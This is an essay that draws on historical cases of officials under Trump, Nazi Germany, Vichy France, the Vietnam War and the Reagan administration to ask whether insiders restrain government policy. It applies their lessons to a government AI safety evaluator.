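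According to Kathleen Clark, the officer first reported the call to a CIA lawyer. The CIA's general counsel took the matter to White House lawyers, one of whom had been involved in moving the record of the call to a classified server. Fearing a cover-up, the officer approached a congressional aide, who advised him to hire a lawyer and see an inspector general. He then wrote a seven-page summary and put the most sensitive material in a two-page classified appendix. He filed both under a law that lets intelligence staff report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general.

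Even this route nearly failed. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", so the acting intelligence director did not have to send it to Congress. The inspector general still told Congress that it existed. Trump, who already knew about the complaint, released the aid two days later. The House impeached him in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

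Kathleen Clark calls the officer's conduct a textbook example of effective resistance. He exposed the request, and Ukraine got the aid, though senators from both parties had also been pressing for it. Trump stayed in office and, two months after his acquittal, fired the inspector general. The officer succeeded because other people had the power and independence to act on what he told them.

### The meeting of January 3, 2021

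After losing the 2020 election, Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his claim that fraud had decided it. Attorney General William Barr told him there was no evidence of this and then resigned. The Senate Judiciary Committee counted at least nine calls and meetings in which Trump pressed Barr's replacement, Jeffrey Rosen, or Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue. Donoghue's notes of one call record Trump saying, "Just say the election was corrupt and leave the rest to me".

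Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the Justice Department's civil division, was willing to challenge the election result. He drafted a letter telling Georgia's legislature that the department had "identified significant concerns" about it and recommending a special session. The January 6 Select Committee's *Executive Summary* calls this statement untrue, because the department had investigated the fraud claims and found nothing that would change the outcome. Donoghue replied that there was "no chance" he would sign the letter. On January 2 Clark told Rosen that Trump had offered to make him acting attorney general, and that he would turn the job down if Rosen signed. Rosen refused, and the next day Clark said he was taking the job.

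Rosen asked to see the president. Before the meeting, one of Rosen's aides put the assistant attorneys general, who run the department's divisions, on a conference call. They agreed almost immediately to resign if Trump removed Rosen. In the Oval Office, Donoghue told Trump that the department's entire leadership would resign and that hundreds more might follow within 48 hours. He added that the leaders were not holdovers from another administration: "You picked them." Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, said that Jeffrey Clark would be running a "graveyard". The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, also threatened to resign and called the letter a "murder-suicide pact".

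Trump withdrew the offer, and the department never sent the letter. New Hampshire Public Radio (2021), reporting on the Senate committee's findings, says he backed down only because of the threats of mass resignation. The committee's Republicans concluded instead that he took his advisers' advice. Both accounts can be true, but Trump had rejected that advice for weeks before it came with a threat to resign.

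The group did not get everything it wanted. Trump forced out the US attorney in Atlanta, BJay Pak, for not backing the fraud claims, and skipped the normal line of succession to replace him. He kept pressing his vice president, Mike Pence, to reject electoral votes until the attack on the Capitol on January 6. Still, the group had to keep refusing for only 17 days, until Biden took office, and it did.

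### A policy that insiders failed to stop

In April 2018 Sessions announced a "zero tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Planning and Implementation* (2021), the policy required prosecutors along the southwestern border to accept every illegal entry case, including misdemeanors, that immigration officials referred to them. Parents who were prosecuted were jailed, and their children could not go with them. In a conference call that May, Sessions told prosecutors, "We need to take away children," according to an employee's notes quoted by The Washington Times (2021).

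Attorney General Jeff Sessions went ahead with the "zero tolerance" border policy despite pleas from senior officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sessions rammed through 'zero tolerance' border policy despite warnings on family separation*. Jonathan White, who helped run the program that shelters migrant children, had warned his superiors for months that separation would harm them. Kirstjen Nielsen, the homeland security secretary, resisted at first, then approved referring parents for prosecution. The government separated more than 3,000 children from their families, according to the inspector general's figures in *Report Details Justice Department's Push to Separate Immigrant Families* (Schulz, 2021).

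Pressure from outside ended the family separation policy. Trump signed an order to stop most separations on June 20, after weeks of public outrage, and six days later a federal judge told the government to reunite the families. Insiders could not even ensure that the government carried out the policy competently. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found that the department's leaders had failed to prepare for it.

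### Erica Newland's two years

Erica Newland joined the Office of Legal Counsel in August 2016 as a junior career lawyer. The office checks draft executive orders for legality, and by custom presidents do not issue them without its approval. When Trump won, she decided to stay. She recalls in *Response* (Newland 2021) that she read Arendt, Luban and Wittes that winter and concluded that leaving would not make anything better, and that she dreaded who would replace her.

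For the first year she sought out the most troubling assignments, because they offered the best chance to make a cruel proposal "a little less cruel and a little more lawful." She thought she had more freedom than most because she was unknown, had no family to support, and could easily find another job. She argued hard with the political appointees above her and occasionally yelled at them. They argued back, which she took as a good sign. She also visited colleagues' offices to vent, partly to stop everyone from getting used to what was happening.

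Then, in October 2018, she and several colleagues received the Attorney General's Distinguished Service Award for their work on executive orders. The government probably would not have honored her if she had been obstructing it much, and she realized how much more she could have resisted. She could no longer tell which fights were worth having, and her cynicism was turning into numbness. She left soon afterwards for Protect Democracy, a group that opposes authoritarian government, but still advised colleagues to stay if they felt they were making a difference.

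Newland changed her mind about that after the 2020 election, as she watched courts throw out the Trump campaign's badly argued lawsuits. In *'I'm Haunted by What I Did' as a Lawyer* (Newland, 2020), she argues that if the department's lawyers had quit early on, attorneys like the campaign's would have had to defend Trump's policies too. She writes that she and her colleagues helped the president's orders survive by removing the worst errors. Her example is the bans on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Lawyers narrowed each version, which in her view also made it more technical and harder for judges to block.

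The history of the bans partly supports her. Judges halted the first version within a week. The third was narrower and spared some people by exempting permanent residents and allowing waivers. But the Supreme Court upheld that version by five votes to four in June 2018, giving weight to the lengthy government review behind it. It stayed in force until Biden revoked it in 2021.

Whether narrowing an order helps depends on what the courts would have done with the original. Suppose a crude order would harm 1,000 people a month, and judges would block it after two months, for a total of 2,000 people harmed. A lawyer narrows it to harm only 600 a month, but this version survives in court and lasts three years, harming 21,600 people. If the crude version had survived as long, it would have harmed 36,000. On these numbers, narrowing reduces the expected harm only if the crude version had more than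 a 58 percent chance of surviving.

Newland now thinks that lawyers in her position should have resigned early and together, when Trump was weak even within his own party. She makes an exception for officials such as prosecutors of routine Medicare fraud, who were not helping Trump stay in power. She suggests that officials who stay should ask themselves how much of their freedom to act they are leaving unused, and whether their competence is giving the government more freedom to act.

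Her evidence on the mass resignation is weaker than her evidence on the narrowing. The campaign's lawsuits failed mainly because there was no evidence of significant fraud, and better lawyers could not have supplied it. Judges also defer to presidents on immigration much more than to losing candidates. And the administration might have found able conservative lawyers to fill the empty posts in 2017. Kathleen Clark instead criticizes Newland for working "in a defensive crouch" while the CIA officer took the initiative. But the officer had an apparent abuse of power to report and a channel that Congress had created for such reports, whereas most of what troubled Newland was policy that courts might well find lawful.

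Someone who accepts the Westminster rule would count her work as a success. Government lawyers did their job by telling an elected president what the law allowed, and he changed his order until it complied. This is a good answer to the charge that she did her job badly, but anyone who gives it concedes her main point, since a lawyer who makes a policy lawful does not restrain it for long.

### Why refusal worked when it did

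| Case | Clearly unlawful or false? | Senior objector? | Allies? | Threat to resign? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Mueller, 2017 | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Planned, but not put to Trump | Mueller finished |
| Travel bans, 2017 | Disputed | No | Few | No | Third version survived in court |
| Family separation, 2018 | Not clearly, at the time | Some | Some | No | More than 3,000 children separated |
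| Leaving Syria, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Mattis resigned | Some troops stayed |
| Ukraine, 2019 | Arguably | No | Yes, mostly outside the White House | No | Aid released, Trump impeached |
| Troops at protests, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Drafted, but not sent | Trump never gave the order |
| Georgia letter, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trump dropped the plan |

The Georgia case was the clearest success and the only one in which every condition favored refusal. The plan required an official to sign a specific false statement for the department, so there was a definite act to refuse. Anyone who signed also risked prosecution or the loss of a law license, so refusing was safer as well as right. "Zero tolerance", by contrast, required prosecutors to enforce an existing law in more cases. Because it involved thousands of separate decisions, no single refusal could have stopped it.

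Rank mattered because Rosen could demand a meeting with the president and Newland could not. Allies mattered because a president can respond to one person's refusal by turning to the next in line, as Nixon did in 1973. In 2021 Trump already had a willing replacement in Jeffrey Clark. The others could not stop Clark from signing, but by threatening to resign together they could ensure that he would sign alone and amid a public scandal. The same method had worked in 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign over a surveillance program they considered illegal and George W. Bush changed it. Kathleen Clark suggests that a group threat of this kind can create new room for maneuver.

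These cases probably make insiders look more effective than they were. Officials who refuse a shocking order tend to testify and write books about it, while those who comply, or who object and lose, usually keep quiet. Trump was also unusually weak in January 2021, because he had lost the election and had less than three weeks left in office.

An evaluator whose manager cancels a loss-of-control test is in a position closer to that of the officials who objected to family separation, and the White House may never learn the evaluator's name. An order to report a failed test as a pass would be much more like the Georgia letter. In that case, it would be worth doing what Rosen's aide did and finding out before the meeting who else would refuse.

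### Did the second administration learn from the first?

Trump has said that his biggest mistake in his first term was picking disloyal people. For his second term, he chose his own former lawyers for attorney general. Pam Bondi had defended him in his first impeachment trial, and Todd Blanche had been his criminal defense lawyer. Blanche was acting attorney general and the nominee for the permanent post when he testified to the Senate in July 2026 (Justice Department, 2026). Jeffrey Clark returned in 2025 to run the White House office that reviews regulations.

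The pressure also reached career staff. In May 2025 the government's hiring plan asked applicants for most federal jobs to write about how they would advance the president's executive orders, though the government later said they could skip the question. When Bondi took office, she told the Justice Department's roughly 10,000 lawyers that they must "zealously" advocate for the United States, according to The New Republic's *The Attorney Who Refused to Help Trump Break the Law*. The department fired one of them, Erez Reuveni, after he admitted that the government had deported a man to El Salvador by mistake. When Newland was weighing her own risks in the first term, the only outright firing she knew of was that of the FBI's deputy director. Bazelon and Poser's *The Unraveling of the Justice Department* reports that in the second term the department has fired more than 200 career attorneys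 and thousands more have resigned. The department says it has replaced many of them.

But Trump wanted loyalty long before anyone threatened to resign over Georgia. James Comey, the FBI director he fired in 2017, testified that Trump had asked for his loyalty in the first week of the presidency. The administration was already shutting out Republican experts who had signed letters against Trump. In February 2020, days after the Senate acquitted him over Ukraine, Trump put a former personal aide, John McEntee, in charge of hiring appointees, and McEntee began looking for disloyal appointees. Trump also had few political contacts when he took office in 2017, and by 2025 he had many more supporters to choose from. He would probably have picked more loyal people for his second term even if everyone had obeyed him in his first term.

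The refusals most likely sped up a change that was already under way and showed the administration which posts mattered, as the timing of McEntee's appointment and the choice of attorneys general suggest. But appointing loyalists does not guarantee obedience, since most of the officials who refused in January 2021 were Trump's own choices. Career staff have also continued to protest. In January 2026, at least six leaders of a Justice Department unit that investigates police killings resigned over the Renee Good case, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump DOJ's Witch Hunt Against Renee Good's Widow*. Resigning in protest is easier than stopping an order, however, and senior officials are less likely to threaten a president together when he has chosen them to prevent that.

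Rosen and his colleagues would have been right to refuse even if they had foreseen all this, because the letter was false and might have helped overturn an election.

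## Did insiders restrain authoritarian regimes?

Officials in Trump's first term could resign and find other work, and courts, Congress and voters could undo some of what the officials failed to stop. Officials under a dictatorship can't count on any of this. Luban tested Arendt's argument on two Nazi government lawyers, whom he chose because both could plausibly claim to have reduced harm. Their careers therefore show what an insider could sometimes achieve, but are little evidence of what most officials did.

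### Bernhard Lösener

Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930, and by 1935 he was the interior ministry's legal specialist on Jews. That September his boss told him to fly to Nuremberg, where Hitler wanted to announce new race laws at a party rally. By Lösener's account, the drafters sent Hitler four versions and he chose the mildest, though nobody has found the drafts. Lösener fought mainly over who counted as a Jew. Some party radicals wanted one Jewish great-grandparent to be enough. The decree that followed in November generally required three Jewish grandparents, which spared most people with two, whom the regime called half-Jews.

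He spent the next six years defending these exemptions. In December 1941 he learned that the regime had murdered German Jews deported to Riga, and he asked for a transfer. He kept doing his old job for another fifteen months before starting the new one. After the war he claimed to have protected as many as 100,000 half-Jews from the Nuremberg Laws, and to have saved 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation.

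Luban believes that Lösener probably saved many lives, but doubts these figures. Lösener took them from censuses and race registries, which counted people who were exempt on paper but not necessarily safe. He also assumed that his arguments had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to spare the mixed marriages, although Himmler may have had other reasons. And the regime would probably have turned on the half-Jews if it had won the war. Still, most half-Jews in Germany survived, so the narrower definition did some good.

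Lösener was sure that a zealous party member in his place "would have brought additional and untold misfortune to countless people." Luban asks why Lösener's superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, would have picked a zealot. Stuckart partly agreed with Lösener, but complained that Lösener's obsession with the Nuremberg Laws annoyed people and kept the two of them from achieving more. A successor chosen by Stuckart might have done the same work more tactfully.

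Lösener's account also says little about his work beyond occasional battles over definitions, though the purpose of his post was persecution. He did admit drafting a letter that recommended sterilizing all half-Jews. He defended it as a way to save them from being killed, and said that he and Stuckart had first made sure that mass sterilization was technically impossible. An official who adds up the good done by staying should also count the effects of the job's routine work, which Lösener never did.

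### Helmuth James von Moltke

Moltke, a count from a famous military family, never joined the party. In 1939 he became an adviser on international law to the military intelligence service, where he argued, often alone, that the armed forces should obey that law. That November he opposed a measure on economic warfare at a meeting where 25 others supported it. He lost, took the matter to his chief the next morning, and won two days later. In March 1940 he insisted that his dissent be recorded in another dispute, probably over the shooting of French prisoners. The next day Hitler issued an order that adopted Moltke's conclusion.

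Many of his other victories were only delays. On November 7, 1941, he attacked a decree on Jewish citizenship in front of 24 officials who supported it, and told his wife Freya that he had halted it for the moment. The government issued it on November 25, making German Jews abroad stateless, including those the regime had deported. In 1942 Hitler ordered German forces to shoot captured commandos. Moltke shamed his superior into signing an objection, but the order stood. The following year he delayed the conscription of forced laborers in western Europe, and calculated that this had given many hundreds of thousands of people ten more days of normal life.

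Moltke openly disputed Hitler's orders at work for more than four years. His family name protected him, as did his agency, which kept its staff files from the Gestapo. An unknown clerk in another ministry could not have relied on either protection. The Nazis later executed Moltke, but not for these objections. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning an acquaintance about an informer. After other conspirators tried to kill Hitler that July, investigators discovered that Moltke had secretly led a group planning a post-Hitler government, and a Nazi court sentenced him to death.

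### Luban's conditions for staying

Luban accepts staying even under such a regime, "but only for those who actually resist" by continually trying to do some good or prevent some concrete harm. To have room to do this, an official needs allies, or at least colleagues who silently sympathize. Luban thinks an official with no allies should leave, because staying means taking part in harm that the official cannot reduce.

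The two careers show that an official's room for maneuver can differ inside and outside his office. Lösener had several allies in the interior ministry, but the SS controlled the deportations and ignored the ministry's legal advice. An AI evaluator with a sympathetic manager could likewise win every argument in the office and still lose the program to a determined White House. Moltke created some of his room for maneuver by speaking first. He told Freya that once one man takes a stand, "a surprising number of others will stand, too."

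These conditions set a minimum, and Lösener arguably met them while helping to write laws that persecuted hundreds of thousands of people. They rule out staying and doing nothing, but they don't define how much good is enough. Luban uses the four factors of complicity to judge that, and by those factors Lösener is far more culpable than Moltke.

### Weizsäcker's "no objection"

Ernst von Weizsäcker was the top career official in the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943. At his trial before an American tribunal at Nuremberg, he said he had worked against the regime from within. The judges found much of his evidence vague. After the war he had written statements to help former subordinates clear their names, but he had never mentioned his own resistance in them. When asked why, he said he was "not a man to boast about himself."

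The tribunal convicted him on two counts in April 1949 and sentenced him to seven years. In December, Military Tribunal IV's *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants* (1949) set aside the conviction over Germany's seizure of Czechoslovakia and cut the sentence to five years. Two of the three judges now thought he had neither planned the seizure nor deceived the governments that might have opposed it. They added that disapproving of it privately would have been no defense if he had taken part.

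Weizsäcker's other conviction stood. Before deporting Jews from France, the authorities had asked the Foreign Office whether it objected. A subordinate approved a reply saying that it had "no misgivings", and Weizsäcker changed this to "no objections". He argued that the decision had already been made. The tribunal held that the Foreign Office was the only agency responsible for advising on international law, so he had a duty to say that the deportations were illegal, even if no one would listen. If he had said so and the government had gone ahead, he would have been entitled to exoneration.

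This standard is easier to meet than Luban's, because it requires the official to give honest advice but not to change the outcome. The tribunal wrote in its *Judgment* that it could not hold Germans to standards of duty that did not apply equally to officials of all nations. An evaluator who objects to a model's release should therefore say so when her agency asks, even if she knows the release will go ahead.

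Leon Powers, one of the three judges, thought his colleagues had gone too far in April. According to Papers Past's *Judge Protests at Convictions of Most of Nazi Defendants*, he accused them of a "strange doctrine" under which anyone who knew of a crime in the government and stayed in his post became guilty of it. That rule would be bad because it would have condemned Moltke. But the majority convicted Weizsäcker over the deportations for the answer he gave.

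Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the Nazi justice ministry for a time, argued at another Nuremberg trial that a worse man would have taken his place. He seems to have been right, since the legal history site Famous Trials notes that brutality increased after he resigned. The court accepted that he loathed the evil he did, but convicted him anyway. He had proposed letting half-Jews choose between sterilization and deportation, and he was responsible for that even if his successor was worse.

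### Did Vichy shield French Jews?

A whole government made the same defense in France. After Germany defeated France in 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, based in Vichy, continued to run the French administration and police. Pétain later described himself as the nation's shield. His defenders say Vichy handed over foreign Jews to protect French ones.

About 320,000 Jews lived in France in 1940. About 75 percent of them survived the war, compared with about 60 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in the Netherlands. Within France, almost 90 percent of Jews with French citizenship survived, compared with about 60 percent of those without it.

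The historian Alain Michel argues that Vichy's bargaining helps explain why so many Jews with French citizenship survived. Robert Paxton and Michael Marrus, whose work shaped the modern view of Vichy, reject the idea that it protected them. They showed that Vichy passed its first anti-Jewish statute in October 1940 without a German order. In July 1942 French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, and that summer Vichy handed over about 10,000 more from unoccupied France. The Germans had too few police in France to do all this themselves.

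Historians who reject Vichy's defense explain the survival rate in other ways. France was large and had remote areas to hide in, and until September 1943 the Italian army protected Jews in the southeast. Serge Klarsfeld gives much of the credit to bishops and ordinary citizens whose protests in the summer of 1942 made Vichy slow its cooperation. Jacques Semelin emphasizes the many small acts of help by neighbors and strangers.

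The difference in Jewish survival between France and the Netherlands cannot show that staying in office saved lives, because officials stayed in both countries. The Dutch government fled to London, but its senior civil servants remained and ran the ministries under a German commissioner, many of them hoping to prevent something worse.

The best evidence that Vichy acted as a shield is that it sometimes refused German demands successfully. In August 1943 its prime minister, Pierre Laval, declined to strip recently naturalized Jews of their citizenship, a step that would have exposed them to deportation. The Germans still needed French cooperation and did not force him. But this also suggests that Vichy had some bargaining power a year earlier, when Laval proposed deporting children under 16 along with their parents before the Germans asked for them. Vichy probably protected some French citizens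 after helping to put them in danger, partly by sacrificing people it might also have been able to protect.

### What the lawyers did for the regime

In *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, Leora Bilsky and Natalie Davidson (2021) argue that Luban concentrates on individuals and overlooks what their work did for the regime as a whole. Authoritarian governments use law to persuade citizens, businesses and their own officials that power follows rules. A lawyer who makes a decree milder may therefore both save people and strengthen the regime. Bilsky and Davidson ask whether a broader definition of a Jew would have threatened enough Germans to provoke a revolt, and whether Moltke's office helped the army and the public to believe that German atrocities were not systematic.

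They offer no evidence that a revolt was likely, but Luban's account of Lösener's tactics supports their suspicion. Lösener knew that appeals to humanity would fail, so he warned that a broad definition of "Jew" might turn every family with a Jewish relative against the regime. If he was right, the exemptions that saved half-Jews also spared Hitler some opposition.

Bilsky and Davidson discuss Georg Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption in the concentration camps. He took law seriously, but convinced himself that the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners of war was legal. When he discovered the gas chambers, he considered telling the foreign press, but decided he could do more by staying and charging the men who ran them with crimes nobody had ordered, such as theft. The plan failed, and the killing the regime had ordered continued.

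An AI evaluator could make a much less terrible version of this mistake. She might become so absorbed in doing the cyber tests well that she stops noticing nobody tests for loss of control. Her careful reports might also lead the public to believe the government has checked for every serious danger. If her superiors allow it, she can reduce this risk by stating in each report what the office did not test.

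Bilsky and Davidson compare these insiders with Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer in private practice who defended opponents of the regime. Fraenkel sometimes advised clients to confess to things they had not done, because a conviction in an ordinary court meant prison, which was safer than a concentration camp. He also secretly wrote about how the regime combined ordinary law with arbitrary force, and published *The Dual State* abroad in 1941. His career shows that an outsider could help individuals without lending the regime authority by holding a government post. But Bilsky and Davidson acknowledge that their approach does not settle whether to stay, partly because insiders could also use the regime's reliance on law against it.

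### Why dictators accept less able officials

The replacement argument usually assumes that a successor would be crueler and just as capable. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gives a reason to doubt this. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Loyalty here means refusing to betray the ruler, which is narrower than Hirschman's use of the word to mean attachment to an institution.

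In the model, a competent adviser is dangerous because he can judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed. Suppose half of all plots have an 80 percent chance of success and the other half have a 10 percent chance. An adviser gains 5 units by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 5 by joining one that fails. A competent adviser joins the strong plots, gaining 3 units on average, and avoids the weak ones, where he would lose 4 on average. A less competent adviser cannot tell the plots apart and would lose half a unit on average by joining one, so he stays loyal.

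A ruler who fears betrayal therefore has a reason to hire the less able candidate, and that reason grows stronger as his position weakens. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's creators calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but unsuited to precise forecasts. The model complicates the replacement argument, because a loyal but incompetent successor may do less harm even if he wants to do more.

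Dictators keep able people in some posts. Elvira Nabiullina had run Russia's central bank for almost nine years when Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the bank's reserves. Within days she more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20 percent, and restricted the movement of money abroad. Bloomberg News reported that she had tried to resign and that Putin had refused. She accepted another five-year term. Annual inflation peaked at about 18 percent that April and then fell. The economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022, although many economists had expected a collapse.

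Putin could tolerate a competent central banker because she commands no troops and he badly needed her skills. She had wide discretion over interest rates but apparently none over the war. Her work protected ordinary Russians' savings and wages, and it also helped the state keep paying for the invasion. A less able governor might have made the war harder to finance, but high oil and gas revenues would probably have kept it going, and ordinary Russians would have suffered more. Her case is therefore poor evidence that staying restrains a regime, though her staying may have spared many people a deeper economic crisis.

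### How much applies to AI policy

An elected government that relaxes AI policy is very different from all of these regimes. It persecutes nobody, and an evaluator who leaves can criticize it openly, whereas Fraenkel had to write in secret. The cases therefore cannot show that the evaluator should resign, and they don't show that she should stay either, because she has several good ways to help from outside and Moltke had few.

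The trade-off between loyalty and competence also exists under elected governments, though it is weaker. Elected leaders seldom fear a coup, but they do fear leaks, obstruction and embarrassing test results. An expert evaluator is better than a novice at recognizing which results would embarrass the government, just as an able adviser is better at recognizing a strong plot. A government that distrusts its experts may therefore prefer people who notice less, even though it will then miss some warnings it would have wanted. Merit hiring and Senate confirmation limit this, but only while leaders respect them.

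How much the evaluator can do therefore depends partly on whether the government needs her skill more than it fears her judgment, which may vary by task. Like Nabiullina, she may have superiors who trust her completely on technical work that serves their aims, such as finding security flaws in Chinese models, but ignore her about the danger that led her to take the job.

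## Are experts who stay still heard?

A government can stop experts from affecting its decisions without firing them. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept their jobs but lost their influence. Thomson, one of the doubters, had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

### Vietnam and the effectiveness trap

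The US government had few real experts on Vietnam to begin with. Senate committees had publicly attacked an earlier group of diplomats for their frank reporting from China during the Second World War, and their successors remembered it. The ambassador in Saigon refused to approve cables that were candid about the enemy's strengths and the weaknesses of America's ally.

As the war grew more important, senior generalists took over from the specialists. Cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants skimmed briefing papers in their limousines, and in a crisis they considered some papers too sensitive to show the specialists. Most specialists were also pessimistic, so leaders preferred energetic "can-do guys". If AI policy follows the same pattern, evaluators will have the least say over the models that most interest the president.

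Senior doubters got a warmer reception. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, the under secretary of state, to be the in-house devil's advocate, and asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters", and Hirschman drew on it for his idea of the "official dissenter". Thomson thought it let Ball feel he had fought for what was right, and let everyone else feel they had given his side a full hearing. Thomson admitted that he had felt accepted when his own boss called him his "favorite dove". In July 1965 Ball told President Lyndon Johnson at length that the United States could not win. A week later Johnson announced he was sending another 50,000 troops. Thomson still conceded that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner.

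Superiors also used doubters to calm the war's critics, because the doubters understood the critics' worries. One of Thomson's colleagues, with about a decade of Indochina experience, spent roughly three-quarters of his time on public relations, including long meetings with outraged Quakers and academics. Thomson had to prepare the White House pamphlet *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. An AI evaluator could similarly end up reassuring outside researchers about a policy she had no part in making.

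Thomson's best-known idea is the effectiveness trap. Officials give way on one issue so that people will still listen to them on the next, then give way on that one too. They also avoid resigning for fear of losing whatever influence they have.

The reasoning behind the trap is sometimes right. Suppose that objecting today has a 20 percent chance of preventing 10 units of harm, so it would prevent 2 units on average. Objecting would also annoy the official's superiors and cut her chance of winning a bigger fight next year, over 50 units of harm, from 30 percent to 20 percent. That would reduce the harm she prevents next year by 5 units on average, but only if the fight happens and she speaks up. If she is sure of both, she should stay silent today. But if the fight has a 70 percent chance of happening, and there is an even chance that she would then find another reason to wait, the expected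 loss from objecting today falls to 1.75 units, so she should object now.

Thomson opposed the policy, and Johnson's advisers may sometimes have listened to the doubters and disagreed. But by Thomson's account, Johnson asked in the summer of 1964 for the widest range of options to consider after the election. His advisers gave him one serious option, bombing North Vietnam, and two that no president would choose. Shutting out the doubters therefore also limited the elected president's choices.

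### Career staff under Reagan

Golden's study of four agencies under Reagan found much more cooperation than resistance. Staff on highway safety and nutrition programs mostly did what the new appointees wanted. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division resisted most, partly because they were a close-knit group whose job was to argue. In 1982 about 100 of them signed a letter protesting the administration's decision to allow tax exemptions for racially discriminatory private schools. The Supreme Court rejected the administration's position the following year.

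Appointees could also work around staff they distrusted. In a 1984 guide from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Michael Sanera advised them to have career staff supply information and work on separate pieces of a policy without seeing the whole. This is understandable when an appointee expects leaks, but an expert who sees only one piece cannot warn anyone that the whole plan will fail.

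Anne Gorsuch took over the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1981, cut its budget by more than a fifth, and relied on a small circle of appointees. Many career staff left. Some who stayed passed documents to Congress and to a group of former officials campaigning against the cuts. Even so, Golden found less resistance than one might expect from people who had joined the agency to fight pollution.

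Congress ended the episode. House committees were investigating whether appointees had mismanaged the Superfund program, which cleans up toxic waste, and used it for political purposes. Gorsuch withheld documents on Reagan's instructions, and in December 1982 the House voted to hold her in contempt. She resigned the following March. A jury later convicted Rita Lavelle, who had run the toxic waste program, of lying to Congress. Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, who replaced most of the senior appointees and consulted career staff again.

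Officials who had waited two years got their influence back, and Ruckelshaus needed what they knew. But their return to influence depended on a scandal, a House controlled by the other party, and a president who wanted the trouble to stop. An expert who hopes for a similar rescue should ask who outside the agency has the power and a reason to investigate it.

### Moving a research office

The Economic Research Service, part of the Agriculture Department, studies subjects such as farm incomes and food aid. In June 2019 the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced that most of its staff would move from Washington to the Kansas City area. He said the move would save money and bring the staff closer to farmers. Many of the economists suspected that he was punishing them for inconvenient findings, such as their estimate that the 2017 tax cuts mostly benefited the richest farm households.

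The department told 171 of them to move and gave them about a month to decide. By the deadline, 99 had declined or not replied, and others left later. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting chief of staff, told a Republican audience that it was nearly impossible to fire federal workers, and called the move "a wonderful way to sort of streamline government". His remark shows that the White House was pleased when people quit, though it does not prove that Perdue wanted them to.

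The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the research service had largely recovered its size and output, but its staff had much less experience. The economists had left without anyone having to dispute their findings or give a reason for dismissing them. An evaluator could lose her job in the same way if the government moved her office across the country, even if her work was good.

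### Birx, Fauci and Bright

In 2020 three senior health officials disagreed with Trump about COVID-19 and handled the disagreement differently. Deborah Birx, the physician who coordinated the White House response, avoided contradicting him in public. In March she praised his attention to the scientific literature, and in April she sat silently while he wondered aloud whether injecting disinfectant might help patients. When she warned in August that the virus was "extraordinarily widespread", he tweeted that this was "pathetic". By then he preferred the advice of Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed many restrictions.

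Birx then visited dozens of states and urged governors to require masks. In her 2022 memoir, she says White House officials cut warnings from her weekly reports to governors, and that she put the warnings back in less noticeable places. She kept some influence outside the White House, but partly by deceiving her superiors.

Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious disease institute since 1984, corrected Trump openly and politely. On March 20, 2020, standing near the president, he said there was only anecdotal evidence for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump was promoting for Covid-19. White House aides limited his television appearances, and in July they gave reporters a list of his supposed mistakes. His job protections made him hard to fire, and he stayed and became Joe Biden's chief medical adviser.

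Rick Bright ran the federal office that funds vaccines and treatments for emergencies. He first supported authorizing hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients only, a compromise he hoped would prevent a plan for wider use. In April his superiors moved him to a narrower job at the National Institutes of Health. He filed a whistleblower complaint alleging retaliation, which the health department denied, and testified to Congress in May. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew the authorization in June because the evidence no longer supported it. Bright did not get his old job back and resigned in October, saying he had no meaningful work.

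Birx and Fauci had influence at first. In late March they persuaded Trump to extend the national distancing guidelines for another month. Fauci may have later lost access to Trump because he was frank, but Birx was tactful and lost hers too. After that, Birx could still reach governors, Fauci the public, and Bright Congress. A government AI evaluator doesn't have their fame, so she should find out early who else is entitled to see her results.

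### Two open letters

On June 9, 2025, NIH staff published the Bethesda Declaration, a letter objecting to political interference in research, canceled grants and staff cuts. More than 600 NIH employees signed it, according to *The Bethesda Declaration*, a follow-up report by Adams, Breeden and other signers. The staff modeled the letter on a 2020 declaration against COVID-19 lockdowns that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had helped write. One organizer, Jenna Norton, signed the letter by name, though Fortune (2025) reports that she had recently worn a mask at a public event to hide her identity.

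Bhattacharya replied that the letter contained "fundamental misconceptions" but defended respectful dissent, according to Michigan Public (2025). He met signers at a roundtable in July. NIH put Norton on leave that November, after she criticized the administration during a government shutdown, and reinstated her about six months later. Most of the other signers faced no penalty.

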